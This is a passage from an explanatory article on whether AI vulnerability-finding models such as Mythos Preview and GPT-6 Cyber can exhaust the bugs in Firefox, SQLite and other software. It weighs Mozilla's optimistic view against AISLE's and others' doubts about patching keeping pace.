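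Two releases are too few to establish that the supply was growing, even though the count rose from 77 to 167. Older counts of published vulnerabilities are even less comparable. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such memory bug. Firefox also switched to a faster release cycle in September, and Mozilla's list of advisories shows a new major version every two weeks in October and November, so each release covers less time than before.

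If the October figures are close to a count of individual bugs, Mozilla was fixing at least eight times as many a month as in 2025, though fewer than in April. According to 何, 27% of Firefox engineers' effort now goes to security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier.

These figures are consistent with a slowly shrinking stock of bugs, but also with stronger models continuing to find bugs that earlier ones could not. Running Mythos Preview again on the current version of Firefox, with its original instructions and budget, would help distinguish the two explanations. If it found almost nothing while GPT-6 Cyber still found dozens of old bugs, that would mean Mythos Preview had exhausted the bugs it could find and the newer model could find others.

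Mozilla could also run GPT-6 Cyber on the version of Firefox that Mythos Preview first searched and count how many of the 271 bugs it finds. This would measure the overlap between the two models' findings, which can't be measured on versions where the bugs are already fixed. The count could be too high, because GPT-6 Cyber may have seen the published fixes in training. Mozilla has not published either test.

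### Can defenders reach the end?

Mozilla believes that all the bugs in Firefox can be found. "The defects are finite," it wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, its April announcement of the 271 bugs. Its argument rests on more than the fact that a finite program contains a finite number of mistakes. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that other people could understand it. Mozilla had seen no type of bug that humans could find and Mythos Preview could not, and the model had found no bug that an elite researcher could not have found. If models are catching up with the best human researchers, and there is no large class of bugs beyond those researchers' reach, then the search can eventually be finished.

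Defenders also need to find only the bugs that attackers can find, not every bug. Until recently, attackers had an advantage because they could put months of expert work into a single flaw. Mozilla expects that advantage to shrink as machines make such flaws easy for everyone to find. If a defender searches first and fixes the bugs it finds, an attacker using the same model is left with only the bugs that are hard to find.

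Some defences remove bugs without anyone having to find them. Mozilla had received several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. It froze these templates by default in the privileged process instead of fixing each case. When Mozilla later read its AI system's logs, it found many attempts at the same kind of attack, all of which the change had blocked.

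New code is less of a problem if models can check it before release. In May, Mozilla was planning to scan each change as developers added it. Google Project Zero had argued, after its SQLite find, that attackers have no chance to use a flaw if developers fix it before release. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

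AISLE, which found many of the recent bugs in curl and OpenSSL, disagrees. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, it accepts that the number of vulnerabilities is finite but argues that nobody is close to finding them all. It says each new model can find some flaws that could not be found before but leaves harder ones behind, and that the hardest flaws anyone can currently find stay valuable. AISLE sells a tool for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if many remain, but the record supports its argument. OpenSSL still had undiscovered flaws after ten years of continuous fuzzing, and in the kernel a stronger model found several times as many root flaws as its predecessor had three months earlier.

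In Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow*, security researcher Johann Rehberger also expected new searches to find more flaws as models and their tools improved. He still thought AI would make systems more secure in the long run, if developers and users could keep up with the patches. But an attacker may get a stronger model before a particular project does, or may use it on a project that has nobody to run such a model.

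Developers also keep adding bugs. In Ozment and Schechter's study, 38% of the reported OpenBSD flaws came from code added after the starting version, and curl's worst recent flaw was fairly new. In a footnote to its optimistic announcement, Mozilla acknowledges that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs may grow at least as fast as the tools improve.

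*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues on more theoretical grounds against expecting to find them all. It draws on results about computation, such as the proof that no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). The paper finds little support for the idea that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is manageably small, and recommends investing in fast patching and in systems that can withstand an attack. But such theorems are about programs in general, so they don't rule out finding every flaw of a certain kind in one particular program, or even proving that none remain.

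Both sides therefore accept that any single version of a program has a limited number of flaws. They disagree about whether developers can fix flaws faster than stronger searchers find them and new code adds more. The answer may depend on the program. SQLite's core is small enough for its developers to know well, and by August AI reports about SQLite had already become fewer and less serious. This is consistent with SQLite running out of flaws that the tools then in use could find. The kernel is far larger and changes every day, and OpenAI's October search examined only 7% of it.
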